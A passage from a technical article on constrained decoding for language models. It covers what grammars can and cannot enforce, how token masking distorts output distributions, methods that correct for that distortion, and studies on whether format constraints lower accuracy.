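Letting a model write code in a field can make it more useful than requiring it to give the answer itself. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested 15 models with questions about JSON data returned by software tools. The models either answered directly or wrote Python code that then ran on the data. Code was more accurate for every model when the question required filtering or adding up entries, but 10 of the 15 models did better by answering directly when they only had to find a value.

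A grammar for Python guarantees that a program has valid syntax, but it doesn't restrict what the program can compute. Python is Turing-complete, which means that with enough time and memory its programs can carry out any computation that a computer can. The grammar allows all of these programs, though limits on tokens, time and memory can still rule some out.

Fields that hold code usually let free text through as well, because most programming languages have comments. Even some very narrow grammars allow them. In *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), models translate English statements into formulas for Prover9, a program that proves theorems in logic. The grammar fixes the logical operators and the order of the sections, but it ends every formula with a comment that can contain any text up to the end of the line. Prover9 ignores the comment, but a person or another program could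 read it.

### What no grammar can select

No grammar can allow all the Python programs that never delete a file and no others. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. A parser is an algorithm that tells, for every string, whether a grammar allows it. If this grammar existed, its parser could therefore tell for every Python program whether it ever deletes a file, which the theorem rules out.

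The file example shows why. For any calculation Q that doesn't touch files, we can write a program that runs Q and then deletes a file. The program deletes the file only if Q finishes, so the developer's parser would accept it if Q runs forever and reject it if Q finishes. That would settle whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem assumes that programs can be of any length. A 200-character field can hold only finitely many programs, so in principle a grammar could list the harmless ones, but there is no general method for working out the list. The developer could also use an inexact grammar, which might reject some harmless programs to exclude all the harmful ones, or accept some harmful programs to keep all the harmless ones.

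A grammar can reject a program without ruling out what it does, because many programs do the same thing. The caller only needs the grammar to allow at least one program that does the job.

### Small languages that do remove programs

Some grammars guarantee a behaviour by leaving out everything that could violate it. SQL, the standard database query language, has commands that read data, such as `SELECT`, and commands that change it, such as `DELETE`. If a grammar allows only `SELECT`, the model can't write a `DELETE` command. The grammar also has to list the functions a query may call, because some databases have functions that change data. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the grammar doesn't have to pick harmless programs out of a general-purpose language.

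Another option is to leave out loops and recursion, so that every program finishes. But any language in which every program finishes must lack some calculation that also finishes. The proof starts with a list of all programs in the language that take a whole number and return a whole number. Given an input n, a new calculation runs the nth program on n and adds 1. This calculation always finishes, but its result differs from the nth program's result on input n, so no program in the language can perform it.

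Most callers will never need such a calculation and are more likely to notice a missing operator. For example, Banerjee and colleagues used a grammar for GSM-Symbolic, a version of the GSM8K maths problems in which variables replace numbers and the model has to return a formula. The grammar allows numbers, variables, brackets, the operators `+`, `-`, `*`, `/`, `//` (division without a remainder) and `%` (the remainder), and the function `int()`, which drops the fractional part of a number. It doesn't include `round()`.

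In one of the problems, a stallholder has no change and rounds all his prices to the nearest dollar. The obvious formula multiplies the number of units sold of each of the three products by its rounded price, which is `round(p1)` for the first. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thinking Before Constraining* that the grammar blocks this formula and makes the model more likely to misuse `int()`. At a price of $2.75, `int(p1)` gives 2 instead of 3, so the formula would give $20 for ten units instead of $30.

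The grammar blocks `round()` but allows `int(p1 + 0.5)`, which rounds every price correctly because prices aren't negative. It gives 3 for $2.75, and it rounds exact halves up, as people usually do, so $2.50 also becomes 3, whereas Python's `round()` gives 2. The calculation is therefore still possible under the grammar. But a model that has mostly seen `round()` in such cases will probably not produce the alternative, and then a restriction on how the calculation is written leads to a wrong answer.

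The practical effect of this is hard to judge because the benchmark's own answer also uses `int(p1)`. Banerjee and colleagues used a solver to check whether each formula was equivalent to the benchmark's answer, so the faulty formula would pass and `int(p1 + 0.5)` would fail. Another problem asks how long fog takes to cross a city `y` miles wide if it covers `d` miles every `t` minutes. The benchmark's answer is `y//d*t`, which for 10 miles at 3 miles every 6 minutes gives 18 minutes instead of 20. The grammar didn't cause that error, since it allows ordinary division.

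Nguyen and colleagues' method, which lets the model reason freely and constrains only the final answer, scored up to 32 percentage points higher than CRANE on this benchmark. The missing operator can explain little of that gap, because a model that wrote `int()` where it should have rounded would lose no marks under either grading method. Nguyen and colleagues graded their formulas by hand and counted `int()` and `round()` as the same, while CRANE's scores came from an automatic check against answers that use `int()`. This difference in grading also makes the 32-point figure unreliable.

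### Constraining types as well as syntax

A program can have valid syntax and still fail to compile. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, gives every variable a type, such as number or string, and its compiler rejects a program that passes a number to a function that needs a string. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) found that 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code from six open models were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors. Context-free grammars generally can't express type rules, because whether a line is legal depends on the names and types declared on other lines.

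Their engine therefore keeps a record of declared names and types as the model writes. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. Without a constraint, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is valid syntax but doesn't compile. The engine searches a graph of types connected by operations for a way to turn the number into a string. It finds `.toString()` and allows the model to continue with it. Some operations can build ever more complicated types, so the engine cuts the search short to make sure it ends. As a result, it sometimes rejects a valid program.

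Computing a full mask this way was too slow, taking over five minutes for every program, so the engine uses the same draw-and-test loop as Guidance. With Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the models, the first token drawn passed the test 99.4% of the time. Generation still took 39% to 52% longer on average than without a constraint.

The six models wrote programs for two sets of short exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. The total number of programs that failed to compile fell from 292 to 94 on HumanEval and from 248 to 117 on MBPP. Preventing every syntax error would have reduced the failures only to 259 and 233. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only a relative 3.5% on average, because most programs had compiled anyway. That gain was 37% when the task was to repair programs that didn't compile.

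These figures come from a test that could hardly have shown any harm from the constraint. The engine doesn't support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and used the engine only to regenerate the failures. A correct program that the engine would have blocked therefore still counted as correct. The test also didn't compare these second attempts with second attempts made without the constraint.

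Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the experiment with the same engine and the same six models but left the constraint on for every program. They ran each HumanEval exercise ten times at three settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval programs that passed their tests in each study. For Biagiola and colleagues, it uses results from the highest temperature because their unconstrained scores there are close to those in the earlier study.

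| Model | Mündler: no constraint | Mündler: constraint after a failure | Biagiola: no constraint | Biagiola: constraint always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |

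Programs written without the constraint did better in all but two of the settings tested, which included two models on MBPP. In those two, Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama at the highest temperature on HumanEval, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The two studies are compatible, since using this engine to retry a failed program seems to help a little, while using it on every program makes results worse.

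The harm comes mainly from valid programs that the engine rejects. Without a constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the engine would have rejected 982 of them (23%). It doesn't support imports, user-defined types, or calls to functions defined later in the program. In one exercise, the model started to call `isPalindrome` before defining it. The engine allowed the letters "is" but blocked the rest of the name, so the model wrote `isNaN`, the built-in check for whether a value is not a number. It then wrote a palindrome checker under another name but never called it, and the program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens or time.

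As with `round()`, the model could still have expressed the calculation by defining the function first. But by the time the engine intervened, the model had already written the earlier lines and couldn't go back to add the definition.

Training can reduce the problem. When Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B to write programs that the engine accepts, its constrained score on HumanEval rose by about 5 points to 77%, still below the 82% the model reached without the constraint. They also tested TOML, a much simpler language for configuration files, for which an engine can accept every file with valid syntax. On TOML, constrained decoding beat unconstrained decoding by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed features from the TOML grammar, performance fell by as much as 97%.

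## Does masking tokens change which answer comes out?

The TypeScript engine did harm by blocking valid programs. A perfect mask never does that, but it can still change which valid answer comes out, because the decoder rescales probabilities one token at a time, before the rest of the answer is generated.

### The probability of a whole answer

Write p for the model's own distribution and α_t for the feasible mass at step t. The rescaling formula given earlier then gives each allowed token the probability

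q(z_t | earlier tokens) = p(z_t | earlier tokens) / α_t

The probability of a whole string z is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, including the stop token. If z is valid, the mask allows all of them, so

q(z) = p(z) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T)

The feasible mass at each step depends on the text so far, so masking usually divides the probabilities of two valid strings by different amounts. It preserves the proportions among allowed tokens at a single step, but not among complete answers. It favours strings along which the model gave more probability to invalid tokens.

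The alternative is to let the model write freely and retry until the output is valid, which statisticians call rejection sampling. It returns a valid string z with probability

p(z | valid) = p(z) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all valid strings. Here every valid string has the same divisor, so a string that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely.

Suppose a model starts its answer with A (probability 0.9) or B (0.1), and the grammar allows both. After A, the model writes the one valid ending with probability 0.01. After B, it always writes a valid ending.

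| | Probability when writing freely | Product of feasible masses | Masking | Retrying until valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with a valid ending | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.01 | 90% | 8% |
| B with a valid ending | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 92% |

With masking, the model picks A nine times in ten and must then write an ending that it would otherwise have written once in a hundred times. Retrying discards most attempts that start with A because they are invalid.

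Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. Their grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1. If a model gives every five-digit binary string the same probability, each of the 17 valid ones should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, *The Parser Already Knows*, 2026). Park and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B for a binary string ending in 1. Its answer ended in 1 about 90% of the time without the mask and 30% with it, because whenever the model started with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000.

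*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in prose where no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it can't finish the word. The feasible mass, which is the total probability of the allowed next tokens, is very low at that point. The decoder could use this to detect the dead end, but plain masking divides the allowed tokens' probabilities by the feasible mass and continues.

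### How far masking moves the model

The formula for q(z) also shows how far masking moves the output from the original model. Dividing by p(z) and taking logarithms gives

log₂(q(z) / p(z)) = log₂(1/α₁) + log₂(1/α₂) + … + log₂(1/α_T)

The average of this sum over the strings that the masked decoder produces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), who introduced the term "feasible mass", call this divergence a "projection tax" in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. In the example it is 0.9 × log₂ 100, or about 6 bits.

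Any method that outputs only valid strings has a divergence of at least log₂(1/Z), which is 3.2 bits in the example. Retrying achieves exactly this minimum. The other 2.8 bits of masking's divergence are its divergence from retrying, and only they measure how much masking distorts the choice among valid answers.

A low feasible mass therefore doesn't always change which answer comes out. Suppose a model gives the opening brace of a JSON object a probability of 0.01 because it is more likely to start with "The answer is". Forcing the brace divides its probability by 0.01, a change of 6.6 bits. But every valid object starts with that brace, so all their probabilities are divided by the same 0.01 and their relative probabilities stay the same.

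Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an object with an `answer` field. The feasible mass was near zero for the first tokens and below 0.53 throughout, and the model answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. They attribute the error to the low feasible mass. But the schema forces nearly the same tokens before every possible answer, so retrying until the output was valid would probably have produced 27 about as often. More likely, the model got it wrong because it had to answer before doing any working. Letting it write an unconstrained draft first, as they propose, would help in either case.

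### When masking can't hurt

Masking never makes a valid string less likely, because the formula for q(z) divides the string's original probability by the product of the feasible masses along its path, and no feasible mass is greater than 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, turn this into a theorem about accuracy. They compare masked and free sampling with the same prompt, the same expected format and the same reasoning before the answer. If the constraint allows the correct answer, masking raises its probability or leaves it unchanged. The probability rises if, at any step on the answer's path, the mask removes a token the model might have chosen.

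The theorem counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. This is reasonable if a program will parse the output, but a person might accept "The answer is 14", and free sampling could then do better. The theorem also assumes that only one string is correct. If several are correct and the grammar blocks the one the model is most likely to produce, as with `round()`, accuracy can fall. Accuracy can also fall when the constraint covers the reasoning as well as the answer, because the mask may remove some lines of reasoning that lead to the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that in that case the constraint could raise or lower accuracy.

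The theorem is consistent with Park and colleagues' result because the two use different baselines. The theorem compares masking with a single free attempt, in which an invalid output counts as a failure, while Park and colleagues compare it with the model's distribution over valid outputs. If B is the correct answer in the example, masking and one free sample each return it 10% of the time, which satisfies the theorem, but retrying returns it 92% of the time.

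Retrying isn't always more accurate than masking, though. If A is correct, one unconstrained sample returns it in valid form 0.9% of the time, retrying 8% of the time, and masking 90% of the time. This could easily happen with the `yes|no` constraint. Suppose a model is asked whether a shop takes cards. It starts with "yes" 90% of the time but nearly always adds a condition, such as a minimum payment, while it adds nothing after "no". Masking returns "yes" 90% of the time, matching the model's unconstrained answers. Retrying returns "no" 92% of the time because it discards almost every "yes" for the added condition.

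The better method therefore depends on why the model's preferred outputs are invalid. If the problem is only how the model writes the answer, masking keeps the answer and removes the extra words. If the preferred answer has no valid version, masking replaces it with a different, valid one that starts the same way, as when `isPalindrome` became `isNaN`.

### Greedy decoding

The formulas above describe sampling, but rescaling has no effect on greedy decoding, so only the blocked tokens matter. If the model's free greedy output is valid, masking doesn't change it, because each token was already the most probable and the mask allows all of them. If the free output is invalid, it would have failed under strict grading anyway. So with the same prompt and strict grading, masked greedy decoding never does worse than free greedy decoding on any question.

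In the example, however, masked greedy decoding returns A, although the complete B answer is 11 times as probable under the original model. Retrying doesn't help because greedy decoding produces the same output every time.

Beam search can help because it keeps several partial answers at each step and extends the most probable ones. With two partial answers, it would keep both A and B and find that B is more probable as a whole. This works only if it ranks them by the model's original probabilities, because A still has the higher rescaled probability, 0.9 to 0.1.

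### Predicting whether an answer will end well

Retrying takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is about nine in the example but can be far more in practice. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 fitted their grammar. At that rate, each valid file would take about 250 attempts.

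Park and colleagues wanted to sample from the same distribution with fewer failures, a goal they call grammar-aligned decoding. They define the expected future grammaticality of a partial answer, c, as the probability that the model would finish it validly if it wrote without constraints. Multiplying each token's probability by the c of the resulting text, and then rescaling, would give exactly the same distribution as retrying. In the example, c is 0.01 after A and 1 after B, so the first-token weights would be 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B. Plain masking in effect treats c as 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is.

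Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is usually impossible. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from earlier samples. It starts with plain masking and records how much probability the mask removed at each step. After each sample, it works backwards through the string and lowers its estimates of c. In the example, one sample that starts with A corrects the estimate to 0.01. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values and never fall below them.

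ASAp can converge very slowly. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral 7B for each of 36 problems, and on some problems the distribution had barely improved after all 2,000. On one problem about operations on binary numbers, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs compared with 12 for masking, but on another problem it produced 69 compared with 363 for masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp is slow because it can exclude an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the length of the output.

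Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, learns to predict c in advance. For each grammar, they sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model and train a small classifier that uses the parser's state, the lexer's state and the next token to predict whether the output will be valid. The decoder then adds the logarithm of this prediction to each allowed token's logit. On average, this reduced the KL divergence from the target distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of masking's. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. SHIM probably works less well when valid outputs are rare, since at the SQLite rate only about four of the 1,000 training outputs would be valid.

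### Running several answers at once

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several masked answers in parallel, called particles, and gives each one a weight equal to the product of its feasible masses so far. From time to time it redraws the set in proportion to the weights, which copies promising particles and drops those heading for a dead end. Suppose nine of ten particles start with A and one with B. After the next step, the nine have a total weight of 0.09 and the one has a weight of 1, so each draw picks B 92% of the time. But there is a 35% chance that no particle starts with B, in which case redrawing can't add one. Overall, the method returns B about 61% of the time with ten particles.

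*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2023) applied this method to language models and reports that it takes about as much computation as beam search. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) used it for Python, SQL, robot goals and molecules, and reports that small open models outperformed models more than eight times larger. The correction for masking can't explain all of this gain, because the system also ran checks that a grammar can't perform, such as testing partial code. But the paper also reports that the best-performing methods were closer to the target distribution.

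The weights require the feasible mass, which takes a lot of computation if the engine has to test every token. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it with adaptive rejection sampling, the draw-and-test loop that Guidance also describes. On its own, this loop distorts answers just as a mask does. Lipkin and colleagues extend it by drawing until a second token passes. Their estimate is the probability that remains after removing the tokens rejected before the first pass, divided by one plus the total number of rejections.

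In the `yes|no` example from the first section, where "Sure" had a probability of 0.80 and the feasible mass was 0.20, this estimate is 0.1 in 80% of runs, 0.5 in 16% and 1 in 4%. The average is exactly the feasible mass of 0.20, and sequential Monte Carlo only needs the average to be right. The loop is faster when the model already tends to follow the constraint, because fewer tokens fail.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) applies a similar idea to whole answers. The method retries until an output is valid, and each failure rules out a family of invalid continuations, so later attempts fail less often. Its samples follow the target distribution exactly. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, the method still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts and took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as SHIM to return a first valid answer.

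### Revising a finished answer

Markov-chain sampling starts with a complete masked answer and revises it. In Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues' version, each step cuts the answer at a random point, writes a new ending under the mask, and decides whether to keep the result. The simplest variant rewrites the whole answer each time. Its probability of keeping the new answer is the new answer's product of feasible masses divided by the old answer's, capped at 1. In the example, the sampler always accepts a change from A to B but accepts the reverse only 1% of the time. It returns B about 66% of the time after ten steps, and this approaches 92% with more steps.

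On Park and colleagues' tasks, ten steps of this variant cut the KL divergence by a factor of about five compared with masking. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also used the SQLite files as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that searches for bugs by running software on many varied inputs. The fuzzer reached 33.7% of SQLite's code branches with files from the best variant and 28.3% with files from masking. However, the variants that came closest to the target distribution had slightly lower coverage than the others. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested only one model and two programs.

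*TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) compares the computing requirements of these methods. Sequential Monte Carlo runs well in parallel on a GPU but needs more memory, while ASAp and Markov-chain sampling generate one answer at a time and can stop at any point. All of these methods need access to the decoder, so a developer using a commercial API can only send the request without structured mode, validate the output, and retry.

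### Training the model to fit the grammar

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) moves the extra work from generation to training. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and it needs no correct answers to do so. For each input, the model generates three sampled answers and one beam-search answer, all under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model scores each answer on how probable it is given the input, and on how probable the input is given the answer. The second score penalises answers that are likely only because they are vague. After training, the model uses ordinary greedy decoding with a mask.

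The experiments used Llama models of three sizes, trained on three tasks. The first task is translating English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language. It is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The other two are assigning research abstracts to fields and finding names in news text. Both are scored with F1, which combines the share of correct items that the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. All scores are out of 100.

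| Task | Model size | Masked greedy | Masked beam search | GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Research fields | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL beat masked greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average. Some of that gain may have come from training on the task's inputs, which can improve the model at the task itself, so it doesn't measure how much masking lowered the scores. The beam-search column is better evidence that greedy decoding was missing good answers, because beam search used the same model and mask. Its gains were large for names but mostly small for the other two tasks.

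Tuccio and colleagues also tried correcting the distortion by sampling on the smallest model, which took about ten times as much computation as greedy decoding. Importance sampling, which weights finished answers by their feasible masses, did better than GrammarRL on research fields (44.2 against 40.0 on the test sets used for this comparison). But on sign glosses, importance sampling scored 30.2 and sequential Monte Carlo scored 23.6, both below greedy decoding's 33.9. The versions tested also weighted answers by other scores, so these results don't isolate the effect of correcting the distortion.

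Each new grammar requires another round of training. That may be worthwhile for a company that runs one fixed task at high volume, but not for a service whose customers each send their own schema.

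## Do format constraints lower accuracy?

Adding a mask can't make a model less accurate if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, the grammar allows the correct answer, and malformed answers count as wrong. Yet several experiments since 2024 found that models scored lower when they had to answer in JSON. Both can be true because a developer who switches from plain text to structured output usually adds format instructions to the prompt as well as a mask, and the model may then write out less reasoning before its answer. A lower score can therefore come from the format instructions, the reduced reasoning, or the mask itself.

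### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared plain-text answers with structured ones on seven tasks. Three needed reasoning: solving GSM8K maths problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The other four were classification, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses for a patient. Each score is an average over nine wordings of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of the tasks. "JSON mode" is the older feature that forces valid JSON.

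| Task | Model | Plain text | JSON requested in prompt | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Diagnosis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
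| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions hurt reasoning but can help classification, perhaps because a restricted set of answers leaves less room for error. They also found a simpler reason for GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on the last-letters task. Every JSON-mode response put the `answer` field before the `reason` field, so the model answered before reasoning. When a model answered in plain text and then converted its answer to JSON, it usually scored about the same as with plain text alone.

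They later tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's enforced schemas, and the differences were much smaller. The model scored 2.9 points lower than with plain text on maths and 1.1 lower on shuffled objects, but 3.0 higher on last letters.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* in November 2024, writing for .txt, a company that sells structured generation. He objected that the structured and plain-text prompts were too different to compare. One structured prompt for Llama included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or list any fields.

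Kurt also objected to the scoring. Tam and colleagues had used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the final answer in each response. When Kurt rescored one set of Llama's recorded plain-text answers, accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a handful of more flexible patterns. The scoring method alone changed the result by up to 26 points. The original paper reports a similar gap for maths, where GPT-3.5 scored 43.7% with a strict pattern and 75.5% with Claude.

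Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored slightly higher on all of them: 78% against 77% on maths, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. These gains are weak evidence that structure helps. The four-point gain on last letters is only six questions out of 150, and the schema restricted the answer to exactly four capital letters.

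Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, also found that Kurt's unstructured prompts for maths and last letters had asked for JSON too. The comparison on those tasks therefore tested the effect of the mask but could not show whether asking for JSON lowers accuracy. When Castillo let the unstructured version answer in plain text, the results for Llama were similar, with differences from −0.5 to +4 points, but GPT-4o mini's result on one task was very different.

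| Task | Worked examples in prompt | Plain text | Function calling, no mask | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0 | 94.3 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| | 3 | 93.9 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Last letters | 0 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| | 3 | 92.0 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| Shuffled objects | 0 | 95.1 | 79.7 | 89.8 |
| | 3 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 65.9 |

The mask probably didn't cause most of the loss on shuffled objects, since function calling without a mask also scored far below plain text. Adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered the enforced-schema version's score by another 24 points, even though the examples didn't change how the mask works. Castillo thought that Tam and colleagues' conclusion might be right but that their test didn't support it, and advised developers to test their own tasks.

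### Separating the request from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effects of the format request and the mask separately. They gave ten models the same questions with no format request, with a format request, and with both the request and a mask. The formats were JSON, XML (which marks fields with tags), Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language for maths). Each format had a place for reasoning before the answer. The tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments.

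Six of the models were open, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave 144 comparisons with plain text on the three reasoning tasks, half of them with a mask. The difference was statistically significant in 76 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about seven. Accuracy was lower than with plain text in 72 of the 76, and 40 of those losses were in maths. Only 7 of the 48 science comparisons were significant, partly because a test with 198 questions can detect only large differences.

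The table gives each open model's average over the three tasks, and the change in percentage points when it had to use a format.

| Model | Plain text | Format requested | Format requested and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |

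Lee and colleagues report that requesting the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points and that adding the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. The 3.9 figure is for a prompt that contained both the grammar and worked examples, but the paper's full results for that prompt average closer to 4.7. Across all the prompts they tried, the average drop from the request was 4.2 points. By any of these figures, the request lowered accuracy more than twice as much as the mask did. Describing the format more fully didn't remove the loss.

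The mask mattered more on maths than this average suggests. The six models lost an average of 6.6 points when the prompt asked for JSON and 11.0 when a mask also enforced it. For XML, the figures were 6.9 and 10.3. The XML grammar may explain part of the extra loss, because it bans `<` and `>` inside the text, so a masked model couldn't write "x < 3" in its working or its answer. JSON poses a similar problem, because a LaTeX command such as `\sqrt` needs a second backslash inside a JSON string. Lee and colleagues treat the formats as pure presentation and did not test either explanation.

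Their scoring also puts the mask at a disadvantage, because they gave credit for correct answers even when the output broke the format. That suits a test of reasoning, but only 55.7% of the outputs had a valid format without the mask, compared with 92.2% with it. An application that rejects malformed output would therefore probably get more usable answers with the mask, despite the 1.6-point loss.

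Scoring also affected the measured loss. Lee and colleagues first marked the maths answers with fixed rules and found an average loss of 10.1 points. These rules rejected correct answers such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the answer key had "3,5,7", and did this more often for structured answers. When a language model judged whether the two answers were equivalent, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the original loss had come from the marking.

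For the writing assignments, five models were asked to write in LaTeX, and another model scored the results. The scores fell by between 4.8 and 15.7 points out of 100. A second round of scoring tested whether the judge simply disliked the markup. With the LaTeX commands removed, the losses were about the same, between 4.0 and 16.1 points.

### Lost room to reason

The reasoning fields in this experiment had no length limit, so the models could have written as much reasoning as they did in plain text. But 71% of the structured answers were shorter, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers whose length changed the most were the most likely to go from right to wrong. In the groups with the largest changes, more than 40% of the correct plain-text answers became incorrect. The pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask.

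This correlation doesn't show that shorter working caused the errors, and answers that became much longer also went wrong more often. Without a mask, about 24% of the correct plain-text answers became wrong, or roughly 15 questions in every 100. The overall score fell by only about 4 points, so roughly 11 questions in every 100 must have gone from wrong to right. Much of the change in individual answers was therefore not a loss of ability.

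Lee and colleagues tested two ways to give the model room to reason. In the first, the model answers in plain text and a second call converts the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with a single structured answer and reduced it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In the second, the model does hidden reasoning before giving a structured answer. This improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

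Hidden reasoning also makes plain-text answers more accurate, so not all of these gains were recovered losses. For example, it raised Qwen3 8B's plain-text score on maths from 84.0% to 91.9%. It is fairer to compare structured and plain-text answers when both follow hidden reasoning. Their averages were then within three points of each other for most combinations of model and task, so hidden reasoning removed most of the gap.

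The second pass often scored higher than the original plain-text answer. Qwen3 8B, for instance, gained about 7 points over plain text on the science questions. Moving reasoning out of the structured answer can't explain a score above plain text. The second pass may have corrected mistakes or supplied a final answer that the first response left out. Giving the plain-text version a second pass too would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra attempt. The second pass roughly doubles the number of tokens.

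Eight of the 11 cases that hidden reasoning made worse were logic puzzles. The experiment capped hidden reasoning at 8,192 tokens, which may have contributed. Olmo 3 7B's score on these puzzles fell from 69.3% to 51.7% with hidden reasoning even in plain text, so the structured format can't be the only cause.

Hidden reasoning didn't help with the writing assignments, where asking for LaTeX still lowered scores by 6.5 to 18.6 points. A second pass reduced the loss to 0.5 to 7.0 points. This suggests that writing in LaTeX makes the prose itself worse, even when the model plans beforehand.

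### Keeping the prompt the same

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested their theorem about masking on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. To isolate the mask's effect, they kept the prompt and the required format the same and only switched the mask on or off. The tasks were problems from GSM8K and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition), and last-letter puzzles with four or eight names.

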